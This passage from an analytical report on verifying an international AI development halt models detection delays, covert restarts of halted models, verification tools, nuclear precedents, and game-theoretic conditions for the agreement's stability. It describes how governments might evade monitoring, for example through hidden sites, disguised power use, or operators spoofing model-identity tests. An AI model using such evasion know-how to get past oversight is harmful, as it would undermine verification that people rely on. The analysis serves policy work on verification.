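| The answer takes effect | Two days to years | The blockade of Cuba; the curbs on Fordow |

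### If findings arrive at random

The simplest model of detection assumes that findings arrive at random, at an average rate of $m$ per month, for as long as the violation lasts. Divide a period of $w$ months into short slices of length $\delta$. The chance of no finding in one slice is about $1 - m\delta$, so the chance of none in the whole period is $(1 - m\delta)^{w/\delta}$. As the slices get shorter, this approaches $e^{-mw}$, which gives

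$$P(\text{found within } w \text{ months}) = 1 - e^{-mw}, \qquad \text{average wait} = \frac{1}{m}.$$

At $m = 0.5$, the average wait for a finding is two months. The chance of a finding is 39% within one month and 95% within six, so one cheater in 20 would go undetected for at least six months.

That may be enough against a slow violation, but it gives almost no protection against a fast one. The table applies the same rate to times from the earlier sections.

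| Violation | Time needed | Chance of a finding before it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Restart at an idle site with the power on | 25 minutes | 0.03% |
| Restart at a powered-down site | 12 hours | 0.8% |
| Restart at a mothballed site, low estimate | 6 weeks | 50% |
| Retraining after a real deletion | 145 days | 91% |
| Restart at a mothballed site, high estimate | 6 months | 95% |

The average wait would have to be 36 minutes to give an even chance of catching the 25-minute restart before it finished. Only live monitoring could achieve that. Catching the restart later would still be useful, because the cheater presumably wants to keep running the model.

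The rate $m$ depends partly on how many people know about the violation. If each of them has a 0.5% chance per month of reporting it, 100 people give $m = 0.5$. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that developers credit 287 people for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If 287 people knew, the average wait for a report would be three weeks. But running a finished model takes far fewer people than developing one. If ten trusted engineers restarted it quietly, the average wait would be 20 months, and longer if the government had picked them for their loyalty.

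The detection rates of independent sources of evidence can be added, so an informant network with a rate of 0.2 per month and a satellite programme with a rate of 0.3 together give 0.5. But one hiding place may defeat all the sources. If there is a 30% chance that the cheater has found such a place, the chance of detection within six months drops from 95% to 67%, and it never exceeds 70% however long the other parties wait.

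A rival should be less reassured by a lack of findings if some violations are invisible. Suppose it initially believes there is a 20% chance that the other side is cheating. Six months without a finding should lower that to about 1% if every violation is visible to somebody, but only to about 8% if 30% of violations are invisible.

Inspections on a fixed schedule don't fit the model, because a cheater can plan around them. If inspectors came on the first of each month, a government could run the halted AI model for a week between visits without being caught, provided it left no traces. Unannounced visits averaging one a month would have a 21% chance of interrupting a week-long run. But they would also leave a 37% chance that no inspector comes in a given month, so a sensible agreement would probably use both scheduled and unannounced visits.

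Baker and colleagues point out that most methods would detect cheating sooner if they were used more often, at roughly proportional cost. Checking declarations every three days instead of every month would cost about ten times as much. They doubt that saving a few hours is worth much when requests for clarification and political deliberation take days. This seems right for training runs, which take months, but a few hours could determine whether the other side learns of a restart before or after the service is back at full scale.

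### Three ways to run a halted model

A cheater could reopen the service to the public, use the model internally at a site the inspectors know about, or run it somewhere they don't.

If the public service reopens, anyone online can see it within minutes. The only doubt is which model is answering, since the operator might offer the halted model under the name of a permitted one. Investigators could repeat questions they asked the halted model before the halt and compare the answers. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator might recognise the test questions and fake the results, though they think the questions may be difficult to recognise. A few days seems a reasonable estimate for confirming which model is running.

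Internal use of the halted model wouldn't show up in any check of public products. How fast others could detect it depends on what else the site is allowed to do. If every server there is supposed to be off, a power meter or heat sensor would reveal a large restart within minutes, and inspectors in the building could confirm it the same day. If the site is allowed to run other models, the halted model would use the same chips and similar amounts of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is likely difficult to tell from power consumption what chips are doing when a state is trying to disguise their use. Investigators would then need to examine the computation itself or hear about the restart from a staff member.

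A small restart at a busy site is even harder to detect. Ten replicas out of 10,000 add 0.1% to the load, which can easily be smaller than the measurement error. According to Baker and colleagues, network taps or security features inside the chips might detect use on this scale, but power meters and similar sensors probably wouldn't.

An undeclared site has no meters or inspectors, so the evidence has to come from satellites, suppliers' records, intercepted communications, spies or people who talk. Hiding a site can also produce evidence. For example, a government that hides a data centre underwater may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and somebody there may talk. But this helps mainly with finding large sites, because a government can set up a dozen servers in an existing building without hiring a specialist.

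Using the model might reveal the cheating, for example by causing a wave of unusually skilful cyberattacks. Baker and colleagues caution that such effects may not be noticeable until the violation has caused harm or given the cheater an advantage.

| Violation | Likely first evidence | Time to first sign | Time to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service reopened | The service itself | Minutes | Days |
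| Internal use at a site that should be off | Power, heat, cameras | Minutes with live meters, days by satellite | Hours to days |
| Internal use at a site running permitted models | Staff, or checks on the computation | Weeks to never | Weeks to months |
| Use at an undeclared site | Informants and intelligence agencies | Months to years, or never | One to nine months |

These times are estimates. The confirmation times in the last row come from the nuclear cases below.

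### Which tools exist

A halt is easiest to verify if the chips are off, because the tools for checking that already exist. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, November 2024), inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, and governments could have a register of chip owners and locations within a year. It recommends permanent cameras where visits would be too infrequent to catch somebody moving and using chips.

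It judged that chips able to report their location securely were at least two years away, and that the vast majority of the approaches it covers needed years of research. One shortcut would be to seal a small, secure processor in with each existing chip. Scher and Thiergart allowed one to two years to develop a version that reports location, and another year to make and install it.

In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, still describes verification technologies as immature and estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on them. It argues that governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to resort to large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, and that intelligence agencies would do much of the work of certifying compliance. It recommends that the US government and industry set up a consortium to build test hardware and a pilot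 data centre, which intelligence agencies would then try to fool.

Experts disagree about whether the more advanced tools will ever be good enough. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that estimates for developing verification hardware that rivals could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Anyone negotiating a halt now should therefore assume that these tools won't be available.

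Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner. Baker and colleagues rate these, along with national intelligence, as the most ready of their six layers of verification. A government that wanted to catch restarts early could insist on regular private meetings between inspectors and data centre staff. It is unclear how well this would work, because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

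Their study covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months, which is the scale of a large training run. This limit matters a great deal for restarts, because a government that ran 50 replicas on 400 chips for a week would fall far below that scale. They chose the threshold partly to avoid intruding on small users, and they acknowledge that small deployments of a powerful model might also be dangerous.

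### Natanz and Fordow

The nuclear record on detecting secret sites is mixed. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older IAEA system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq, for example, came close to a bomb despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and Baker found no known major failures in its strongest version, though some violations may have gone undetected. The IAEA also depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services.

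Iran's two main enrichment sites show how long the later steps can take. An Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz in August 2002. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, in September 2009.

| | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Construction under way | 2001 | 2006, possibly earlier |
| Public exposure | August 2002 | September 2009 |
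| First IAEA visit | February 2003 | October 2009 |
| Next UN sanctions on Iran | December 2006 | June 2010 |
| First curb on enrichment there | Late 2003, by agreement | January 2014, by agreement |

Natanz was under construction for roughly a year and a half before the public heard of it, and Fordow for about three years. Western intelligence services had been watching Fordow for some time before the announcement. Governments often have reasons to wait, such as protecting a source or gathering enough evidence to convince others, so they may expose a site long after somebody first noticed it.

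The IAEA got into Natanz six months after the plant was exposed, and into Fordow after only one month. The responses took much longer. Iran suspended enrichment at Natanz about 14 months after the exposure and resumed it in early 2006. It started enriching at Fordow in December 2011, more than two years after that plant was exposed, and no agreement curbed the work there until more than four years after the exposure.

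Part of the delay came from arguments about the rules. Iran maintained that it didn't have to declare a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived, which was a reasonable reading of the rules that applied to it in 2002. Similar arguments could delay the response to a violation of an AI halt if its terms don't specify whether a retrained or compressed version of a halted model counts as the same model.

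Other governments had time for these delays because neither plant was enriching uranium when it was exposed. The first centrifuges ran on uranium almost a year later at Natanz and two years later at Fordow. A hidden data centre also takes time to build, but a government that has kept the weights could run the halted model there as soon as the first few servers had power.

### False alarms

Investigators could shorten the delay by acting on weaker evidence, but they would then accuse more innocent parties. If inspectors monitor 500 data centres and each produces one false alarm every ten years, they will receive about one false alarm a week. If a real violation happens once every five years, only about one alarm in 250 is genuine.

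One response to an alarm is to switch off the site while investigators find the cause. Baker and colleagues list this among their options for extreme cases and warn that it could be very expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, a price they use in another calculation, pausing permitted work on 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day. Fifty pauses a year, each lasting five days, would cost $1.2 billion.

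They suggest taking the easier steps first. Inspectors would ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and then demand access that the agreement wouldn't normally allow. The United States and the Soviet Union created a permanent commission for questions about compliance in 1972. Asking first is sensible when most alarms are false, but it gives a real cheater more time. A cheater might also trigger false alarms on purpose until the other side stopped taking them seriously.

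False alarms between states can do far more harm than wasting computing time. In August 1998, news broke that US intelligence agencies suspected a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. North Korea demanded $300 million for a visit. American inspectors got in nine months later and found empty tunnels. By then the United States had promised large amounts of food aid, which it denied was payment for access. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over stocks of banned weapons that turned out not to exist.

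A government that makes accusations it can't support will also find it harder to persuade others next time. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes how the Reagan administration failed to convince allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many allies concluded that they couldn't trust American evidence. Roberts adds that allies may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in a punishment.

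### Iklé's question

Detecting a violation correctly and in time does little good if nobody has prepared a response. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, made this argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He wrote that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. In "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), he reviewed the possible consequences and found most of them weak.

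He had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious governments than on reckless ones, and thought they would be hard to keep up. The injured country might care more about its other plans with the violator than about punishing a past violation.

That leaves military measures, of which Roberts distinguishes two kinds in Iklé's article. Restorative measures bring back the situation that existed before the agreement. They deter very little, since a cheater who is caught ends up no worse off than without the agreement, and one who isn't caught ends up better off. Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off, for example through a large arms build-up. That threat is believable only if the injured country is visibly willing to pay for the build-up and risk a more intense arms race.

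If one side cheats on an AI halt, the obvious restorative measure is for the other side to switch its own systems back on. This could be very quick, but the cheater would keep whatever it had gained in the meantime.

When Roberts returned to the question 40 years later, governments had more ways to respond. They had set up bodies to handle disputes about compliance, and the US negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea towards its 1994 agreement. But wide membership now meant that some members were too far from the danger to care much about a violation. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries showed little in Iraq's. In a halt between two rivals, the injured side would at least have a strong reason to act.

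The random-arrival model shows how much a slow answer costs. Let $W$ be the response window and $R$ the response delay, both in months. The chance that an answer takes effect in time is

$$P = 1 - e^{-m(W-R)} \quad \text{if } W > R, \text{ and otherwise } 0.$$

With $m = 0.5$, a three-month window and a two-month response delay, the chance is 39%. Either doubling the rate of findings or cutting the response delay to one month raises it to 63%. If the response delay is as long as the window, better detection doesn't help.

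Governments can respond faster if they choose their response in advance. In the Cuban case, six of the ten days passed between Kennedy's first briefing and his announcement, so a prepared response might have taken effect in about four days. With a false alarm every week, however, it would be reckless to launch that response on an alarm alone.

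## Comparing the delay with the advantage gained

A government that catches its rival cheating has two possible aims, which need separate tests. It may still have time to stop the rival from restarting its halted system. If it is too late for that, the government can restart its own system and try to limit how long the rival is ahead.

Prevention succeeds if

$$\text{detection delay} + \text{response delay} < \text{breakout time}.$$

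Matching succeeds if the cheater's head start is too short to matter. The cheater has its system back after its own restart time, $r_c$. The honest side first has to detect the violation, which takes $D$, then decide what to do, which takes $L$, and then restart, which takes $r_h$. The head start is the difference:

$$H = D + L + r_h - r_c.$$

Suppose detection takes 60 days and the decision takes 14. For the prevention test, suppose also that the government's chosen response stops the cheater immediately, which is a generous assumption.

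| Honest side's restart | Cheater's restart | Time left to stop the cheater | Head start if nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2 days | None: the answer comes 72 days late | 74 days |
| 180 days | 180 days | 106 days | 74 days |
| 180 days | 2 days | None: the answer comes 72 days late | 252 days |
| 2 days | 180 days | 106 days | None: the honest side is ready 104 days earlier |

When both sides restart at the same speed, the restart times cancel, so slowing both restarts from two days to 180 doesn't shorten the head start. But the slower restart does give the honest side 106 days to act, which would have been more than enough for the blockade of Cuba and far too little for UN sanctions on Iran. A 180-day restart would probably involve more people and equipment than a two-day one, so detecting it might take less than 60 days.

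The 74-day figure is no more reliable than the 60-day figure used to calculate it. In the earlier random-arrival example, one cheater in 20 goes undetected for at least six months and would get a head start of more than 190 days.

### Deletion that nobody can check

In the 252-day case, a country deleted its weights in good faith while its rival secretly kept a copy. The honest country's deletion accounts for 178 of those days. Had it kept its weights, it would have been 74 days behind.

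This gives each government a reason to keep a copy whatever it expects the other to do. If the rival has also kept one, a copy reduces the rival's head start from 252 days to 74. If the rival has deleted its weights, a copy lets the government restart first. Both governments can work this out, so neither has much reason to believe the other's promise to delete. A deletion clause that nobody can verify may well lead both governments to keep secret copies, and it puts any government that complies at a disadvantage.

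The parties would be safer agreeing only on delays that they can check on both sides. Custody of the chips can slow two large services by similar amounts, and each side can see whether the other's chips are still in place. Deletion makes more sense for models trained entirely under inspection.

### What a head start buys

Revenue is the easiest advantage to price. Anthropic's revenue run rate, which scales up sales from a recent period to a full year, was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At that rate, 74 days of revenue are worth about $16.4 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion, or about $10.1 billion for 74 days. Using the previously reported figure, it would have been about $14 billion.

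But a cheater can't collect this money in secret. If it reopens the service to the public, the other side will notice within minutes, so the 60 days for detection no longer count toward the head start. That leaves about 14 days, worth $3.1 billion at Anthropic's run rate.

The cheater might keep some of the customers it wins in those two weeks, but commercial leads in AI don't seem to last very long. OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026, then raised its quarterly revenue by nearly 50% with new models and price cuts (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to around 47%, and the company warned in its filing of a further slowdown (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026). OpenAI's recovery may not have lasted either. Its run rate was still about $50 billion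 at the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

A bigger financial motive for cheating may be the cost of computing commitments during a halt. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, an average of about $9 billion a month. If the payments still fell due during a halt, the company would have a strong reason to press its government to end the halt.

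The military and cyber value of a head start is much harder to estimate, and it doesn't grow steadily with time. Ten hidden replicas of the example model, each producing 86 million tokens a day, would produce about 64 billion tokens in 74 days. If finding one usable flaw in the rival's software took 100 million tokens, which is purely a guess, the cheater would find about 640 flaws. The honest side could restart its own model and look for the same flaws, but the cheater could have used them by then. A flaw also stays useful until somebody repairs it, so this advantage can outlast the head start.

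Faster research is the third kind of advantage. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it would rise by about 2.8 points in 74 days. This figure applies only if the cheater also resumes training, because running a halted model doesn't improve it.

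A cheater that only restarts inference still gains an advantage over a rival limited to weaker permitted models. If the permitted models are four months behind the halted model, the gap is nearly five points from the first day and stays that size until someone trains a better model or the honest side restarts too.

The advantage also depends heavily on timing, which the average does not show. Gan models an 18-month period that begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. By Gan's formula, 74 days of full-speed work cover about 3% of that distance at the start of the period and about 45% at the end. A head start that is harmless early in the period could therefore be decisive near its end.

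### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan's paper includes the prevention test in a complete model of an agreement. The agreement halts only the development of stronger models, and it must prevent the weaker country from secretly catching up with the stronger one.

The simplest version assumes that the follower's own research advances at a constant speed $a$. Diffusion of knowledge from the leader closes a share $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader stops, a gap of size $G$ shrinks at the rate $a + \delta G$. Starting from $G_0$, it reaches zero after

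$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln(1+u), \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}.$$

The number $u$ compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Before the halt, a follower that was keeping pace covered the gap in $G_0/(a+\delta G_0)$ months, which is its lag behind the leader. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

$$\frac{T}{\text{lag}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}.$$

The ratio of catch-up time to lag is always above one, because diffusion slows as the gap closes. The AI Futures Project's scenario has a six-month lag and a catch-up time of about 12 months, so the ratio is about 2 and $u$ is about 3.9. Diffusion would then supply 80% of the follower's progress at the start, close to the 81% in Gan's fuller version.

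Nobody has measured that share. Gan infers it from two judgements in a scenario, and it is sensitive to them. It would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

Because chips accumulate during the pause, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. After two years, the leader has the same lead but less than half as long to react. Gan defines the response window as the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to resume its own development.

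Because the window shrinks, any fixed standard for detection is risky. Suppose the parties decide at the outset that finding a violation within a year is good enough. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, the inspectors have met the standard, but the follower had already overtaken the leader more than a month earlier.

### The four payoffs

Gan then asks whether the two governments would choose to comply. Each puts a value $Y$ on surviving and an extra value $Z$ on strategic control, which they share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is $p_0$ if neither develops stronger models, $p_1$ if one does and $p_2$ if both do. Developing stronger models reduces a government's payoff by $c$, and pausing reduces it by $d$. In Gan's main example, $Y=1$, $Z=4$, $c=0.8$, $d=0.2$, $p_0=10\%$, $p_1=20\%$ and $p_2=40\%$.

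| What happens | Payoff to the country | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival doesn't answer | $V_{\text{cheat}} = (1-p_1)(Y+Z)-c$ | 3.2 |
| Both pause | $V_{\text{pause}} = (1-p_0)(Y+Z/2)-d$ | 2.5 |
| Both race | $V_{\text{race}} = (1-p_2)(Y+Z/2)-c$ | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | $V_{\text{wait}} = (1-p_1)Y-d$ | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, advancing yields a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5. If the other advances, it yields 1.0 instead of 0.6. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused. Lower catastrophe risk provides 0.9 of that 1.5 gain, and saved development costs provide the other 0.6.

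Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of $m$ per month. If a finding arrives within the window of $w$ months, the honest country restarts and the cheater gets only the race payoff. The honest country really would restart, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting 0.6. Cheating then doesn't pay if

$$e^{-mw}V_{\text{cheat}} + (1-e^{-mw})V_{\text{race}} \le V_{\text{pause}}.$$

Rearranging gives the least monitoring that deters:

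$$m \ge \frac{\xi}{w}, \qquad \xi = \ln\frac{V_{\text{cheat}}-V_{\text{race}}}{V_{\text{pause}}-V_{\text{race}}} = \ln\frac{2.2}{1.5} \approx 0.383.$$

Each country also has to pay for monitoring, at a cost of 27 for each unit of $m$ in the example. It will not pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so the most monitoring it will accept is $1.5/27 \approx 0.056$ findings per month. An agreement is possible only if the least monitoring that deters is no more than this. The two are equal when

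$$w = \frac{0.383}{0.0556} \approx 6.89 \text{ months},$$

which Gan calls the critical window. If the response window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries.

### When the agreement stops working

The table shows how Gan's example unfolds if the leader can resume development immediately. For comparison with the last column, the payoff from racing is 1.0.

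| Month of the pause | Response window | Least monitoring that deters (findings per month) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The window passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, near the end of the period the model covers. If it costs twice as much, cooperation never starts. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

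A slow response also moves the date much earlier. If the leader needs one month to resume development, the date falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, the date falls to month 10.9. With the earlier example's 14 days for a decision and two days for a restart, the date would be about month 17. If the leader needed 180 days to restart, the follower's catch-up time would have to be more than 13 months, but it is only 12 months on the first day. By this test, the two countries could not begin an agreement if the leader had made its own restart that slow.

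The amount of monitoring in the table is surprisingly small. At the start, the average wait for a finding is about 31 months, and a cheater has only a 32% chance of being caught within the 12-month window. That is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. Lowering that chance to 10% would take 0.19 findings per month at a cost of 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the agreement. Shortening the average wait to 60 days, as in the two tests, would cost about nine times that gain.

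Deterrence in Gan's sense is a much weaker goal than prevention. It might satisfy an economist who is confident about the other side's payoffs, but a defence ministry would probably want a better chance of success.

### Rivals of similar strength

Gan's follower is weak. Its own research progresses only as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's compute, and it depends on diffusion for the rest of its progress. A stronger follower depends less on diffusion and keeps up its speed as the gap closes. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months and takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter. At the example's prices, no agreement is possible with such a rival, but an agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much.

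Under Plan A's figures, the United States has ten times China's computing power before the deal. In Gan's model, China's own research would then run at the square root of one tenth, or about 32%, of the American pace. Gan's variants at 27% and 42% end at months 8.0 and 2.5, and interpolating between them suggests a date around month six, much earlier than 18.9 months. This rough estimate assumes that both countries use their chips equally well.

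If the two countries are exactly equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately. The response window is zero, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Gan avoids this result by assuming that a lead has to reach a certain size to be decisive. Let $\Delta$ be the number of months of full-speed progress, measured from the start of the 18-month period, that would make a lead decisive. After $t$ months of pause, the window is

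$$w(t) = 12\,\log_2\!\left[1+\left(2^{\Delta/12}-1\right)2^{-t/12}\right].$$

With $\Delta = 12$, the window is 12 months at the start and $12\log_2 1.25 \approx 3.9$ months after two years.

| Lead that counts as decisive | Window at the start | Window after 24 months | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead at all | 0 | 0 | Never |
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | Never |
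| 9 months | 9.0 months | 2.7 months | Month 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 3.9 months | Month 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18.0 months | 6.5 months | Month 22.8 |

Whether evenly matched parties can reach an agreement therefore depends almost entirely on how large a lead must be to matter, which nobody knows.

The leader can also cheat. In the main example, Gan uses a fixed 12-month window for catching the leader. If that window shrinks as compute grows, and a 12-month lead is decisive, the agreement between the original leader and follower also ends at month 12.4.

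### How far to trust the dates

The month 18.9 figure depends on payoffs that Gan chose, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and strategic control. If the value of control, $Z$, is doubled from 4 to 8 and everything else stays the same, the payoffs are 4.3 for pausing, 6.4 for cheating and 2.2 for racing. The critical window rises to 8.9 months, and cooperation ends at about month 11. If $Z$ is 2 instead, cheating and pausing both have a payoff of 1.6, so the temptation to cheat disappears even without monitoring.

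The result also depends heavily on the stated risks. In the simulation behind the game, a race that starts at the beginning of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with the 40% used for the payoffs, while a full 36-month pause has a 2.3% chance. With those figures, a leader who caught the follower cheating early would rather wait than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to face this kind of choice, between the risk that a covert project succeeds and the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

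Gan also treats being overtaken as the loss of the leader's strategic position. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the whole 36 months. But the leader restarts with far more computing power and reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps for a cyberattack or to coerce its rival.

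Some simplifications probably make the dates too late. The game assumes that every finding is true and that everyone accepts it, and it ignores the chance of a catastrophe before the finding arrives. Other simplifications make the dates too early, since governments that expect to renew an agreement repeatedly have more to lose by cheating once. Safety research can also extend the agreement. If the follower must match the leader's safety research and inspectors can verify this, pausing becomes less risky, and Gan's date moves from month 18.9 to 25.5. Even when all the conditions hold, racing remains a stable outcome, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

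The biggest limitation for a halt on inference is that Gan measures the time it takes to develop new capabilities. If a service can restart in two days and a response takes 16 days, the window is zero and no finite amount of monitoring deters cheating. The window would be long enough only if the cheater had to use the restarted model for more than seven months to gain a decisive advantage. That seems possible for a slow commercial or scientific advantage, but much less likely for a cyberattack.

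Under all these changes, the time to respond probably still shrinks as chips accumulate, as Gan found. The exact month is useful only for comparing one version of the agreement with another.

### Earlier inspection games

Gan's deterrence test belongs to the study of inspection games, which began with Cold War work on arms control. In these games, an inspector with limited resources checks on somebody who may gain by breaking the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with the example of ticket inspectors in Munich. A passenger gains nothing on average by dodging the fare if the chance of meeting an inspector equals the fare divided by the fine.

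For a state under an arms control treaty, let $g$ be its gain from undetected cheating and $b$ its loss if it is caught, both compared with complying. The state complies if the chance of escaping detection is less than

$$\frac{1}{1+g/b}.$$

In Gan's example, a party gains $3.2-2.5=0.7$ by cheating undetected and loses $2.5-1.0=1.5$ if caught, so the limit is 68%, the same chance of success that Gan finds at the point of deterrence. Gan adds to this old condition by connecting it to a response window that shrinks as computing power grows, and by asking whether the parties would pay for the monitoring.

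The two tests for an AI halt also have counterparts in this literature. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, separate "critical time" games from "playing for time" games. In a critical-time game, as in the prevention test, the inspector wins by detecting the violation before a deadline, such as the IAEA's conversion time, and loses otherwise. In a playing-for-time game, as in the matching test, every extra day before detection benefits the cheater. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, also assume that the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the delay.

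A simple playing-for-time game shows the value of surprise inspections. Suppose a thorough inspection at the end of each year will find any violation, and the inspector can add one more during the year. If the cheater can see when the extra inspection happens, the inspector's best date is the middle of the year. The cheater can then start on the first day or just after the extra inspection, and has about 183 days before detection either way. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyzes this kind of game, in which the cheater can react to each inspection.

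In a version H. Diamond worked out in 1982, the cheater can't see the inspection and the inspector randomizes its date optimally. The average time to detection then falls to about 134 days, and the smallest penalty that deters cheating falls from 50% to about 37% of a year's gain. Surprise helps less when inspections are unreliable. If the extra inspection misses half of all violations, the average is 243 days when the cheater can see it and 221 days when they can't. Staff at an AI data centre would notice inspectors at the gate, so the lower figures apply better to remote monitoring whose timing the operator can't see.

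Avenhaus also finds that false alarms can undermine compliance. If false alarms harm both sides, an inspector who expects everyone to comply would rather not inspect, which makes cheating attractive. The inspector can solve this by publicly committing to inspect anyway. This problem doesn't arise in Gan's model because the countries pay for monitoring before either decides whether to cheat. In a real halt, inspection budgets would come up for renewal every year, and after several years without incident they would be an obvious target for cuts.

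### When inspection itself is a threat

In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring is the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this cost usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. They argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections that reveal cheating can also reveal weaknesses, which the other side can use in a war or an arms race.

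In one model of arms control, one state might arm and another monitors it. An agreement must provide enough transparency to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more transparency than is safe for the monitored state, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

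If inspections revealed cheating immediately and nothing else, an agreement would always be possible, even if one side could arm very quickly and the other could respond only slowly. When a violation occurred, the slow side would be in the same position as without an agreement, and both sides would have saved money in the meantime. In the 74-day example, perfect monitoring would remove the 60 days of detection and leave 14. Immediate detection would not make the restart preventable, however. Scher and colleagues note that the methods in their draft for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones.

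Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the most successful arms limits covered large warships, which governments could count reliably through espionage. Britain resisted the inspections that broader limits would have needed because it feared exposing its military weaknesses.

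If large data centres are switched off during a halt, a rival can check much of it from outside, as with the warship limits. Checking which model is running at a site that stays open is much more intrusive. Inspectors might have to examine the contents of chip memory, which could reveal unreleased models or military work, or even let them copy the weights. They would also learn the layout of buildings that their government might want to attack.

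*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma in which governments want to limit a military technology without giving up its civilian uses. The more civilian AI an agreement permits, the more sites will run permitted models on the same chips that forbidden models would use, and the further inside those sites inspectors will need to look. In Gan's model, the extra inspectors would be an expense. But a government with secrets in the same building might refuse the agreement because of them, even if someone else paid.

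## Keeping one's own ability to restart as a deterrent

A government that keeps its weights and chips risks less by joining a halt, and its rivals know that if they cheat, it could restart too. That might keep an agreement in place even where governments won't let inspectors look closely. But if both sides can restart within an hour, a false rumour of cheating could lead them to do so before anyone has checked it.

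One argument for keeping the ability to restart is that a government without it could fall far behind a rival. In the earlier example, the government with the much slower restart ended up 252 days behind. Fear of that outcome could stop a government from joining a halt at all. Retained weights and chips are also insurance against a third country that never joined. A threat to restart is credible only if the government has kept something to restart, and in Gan's model the injured side must also prefer racing to waiting.

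Nuclear strategists have debated the same idea for 80 years, mostly for a world in which countries have given up nuclear weapons but still know how to build them.

### Factories in place of bombs

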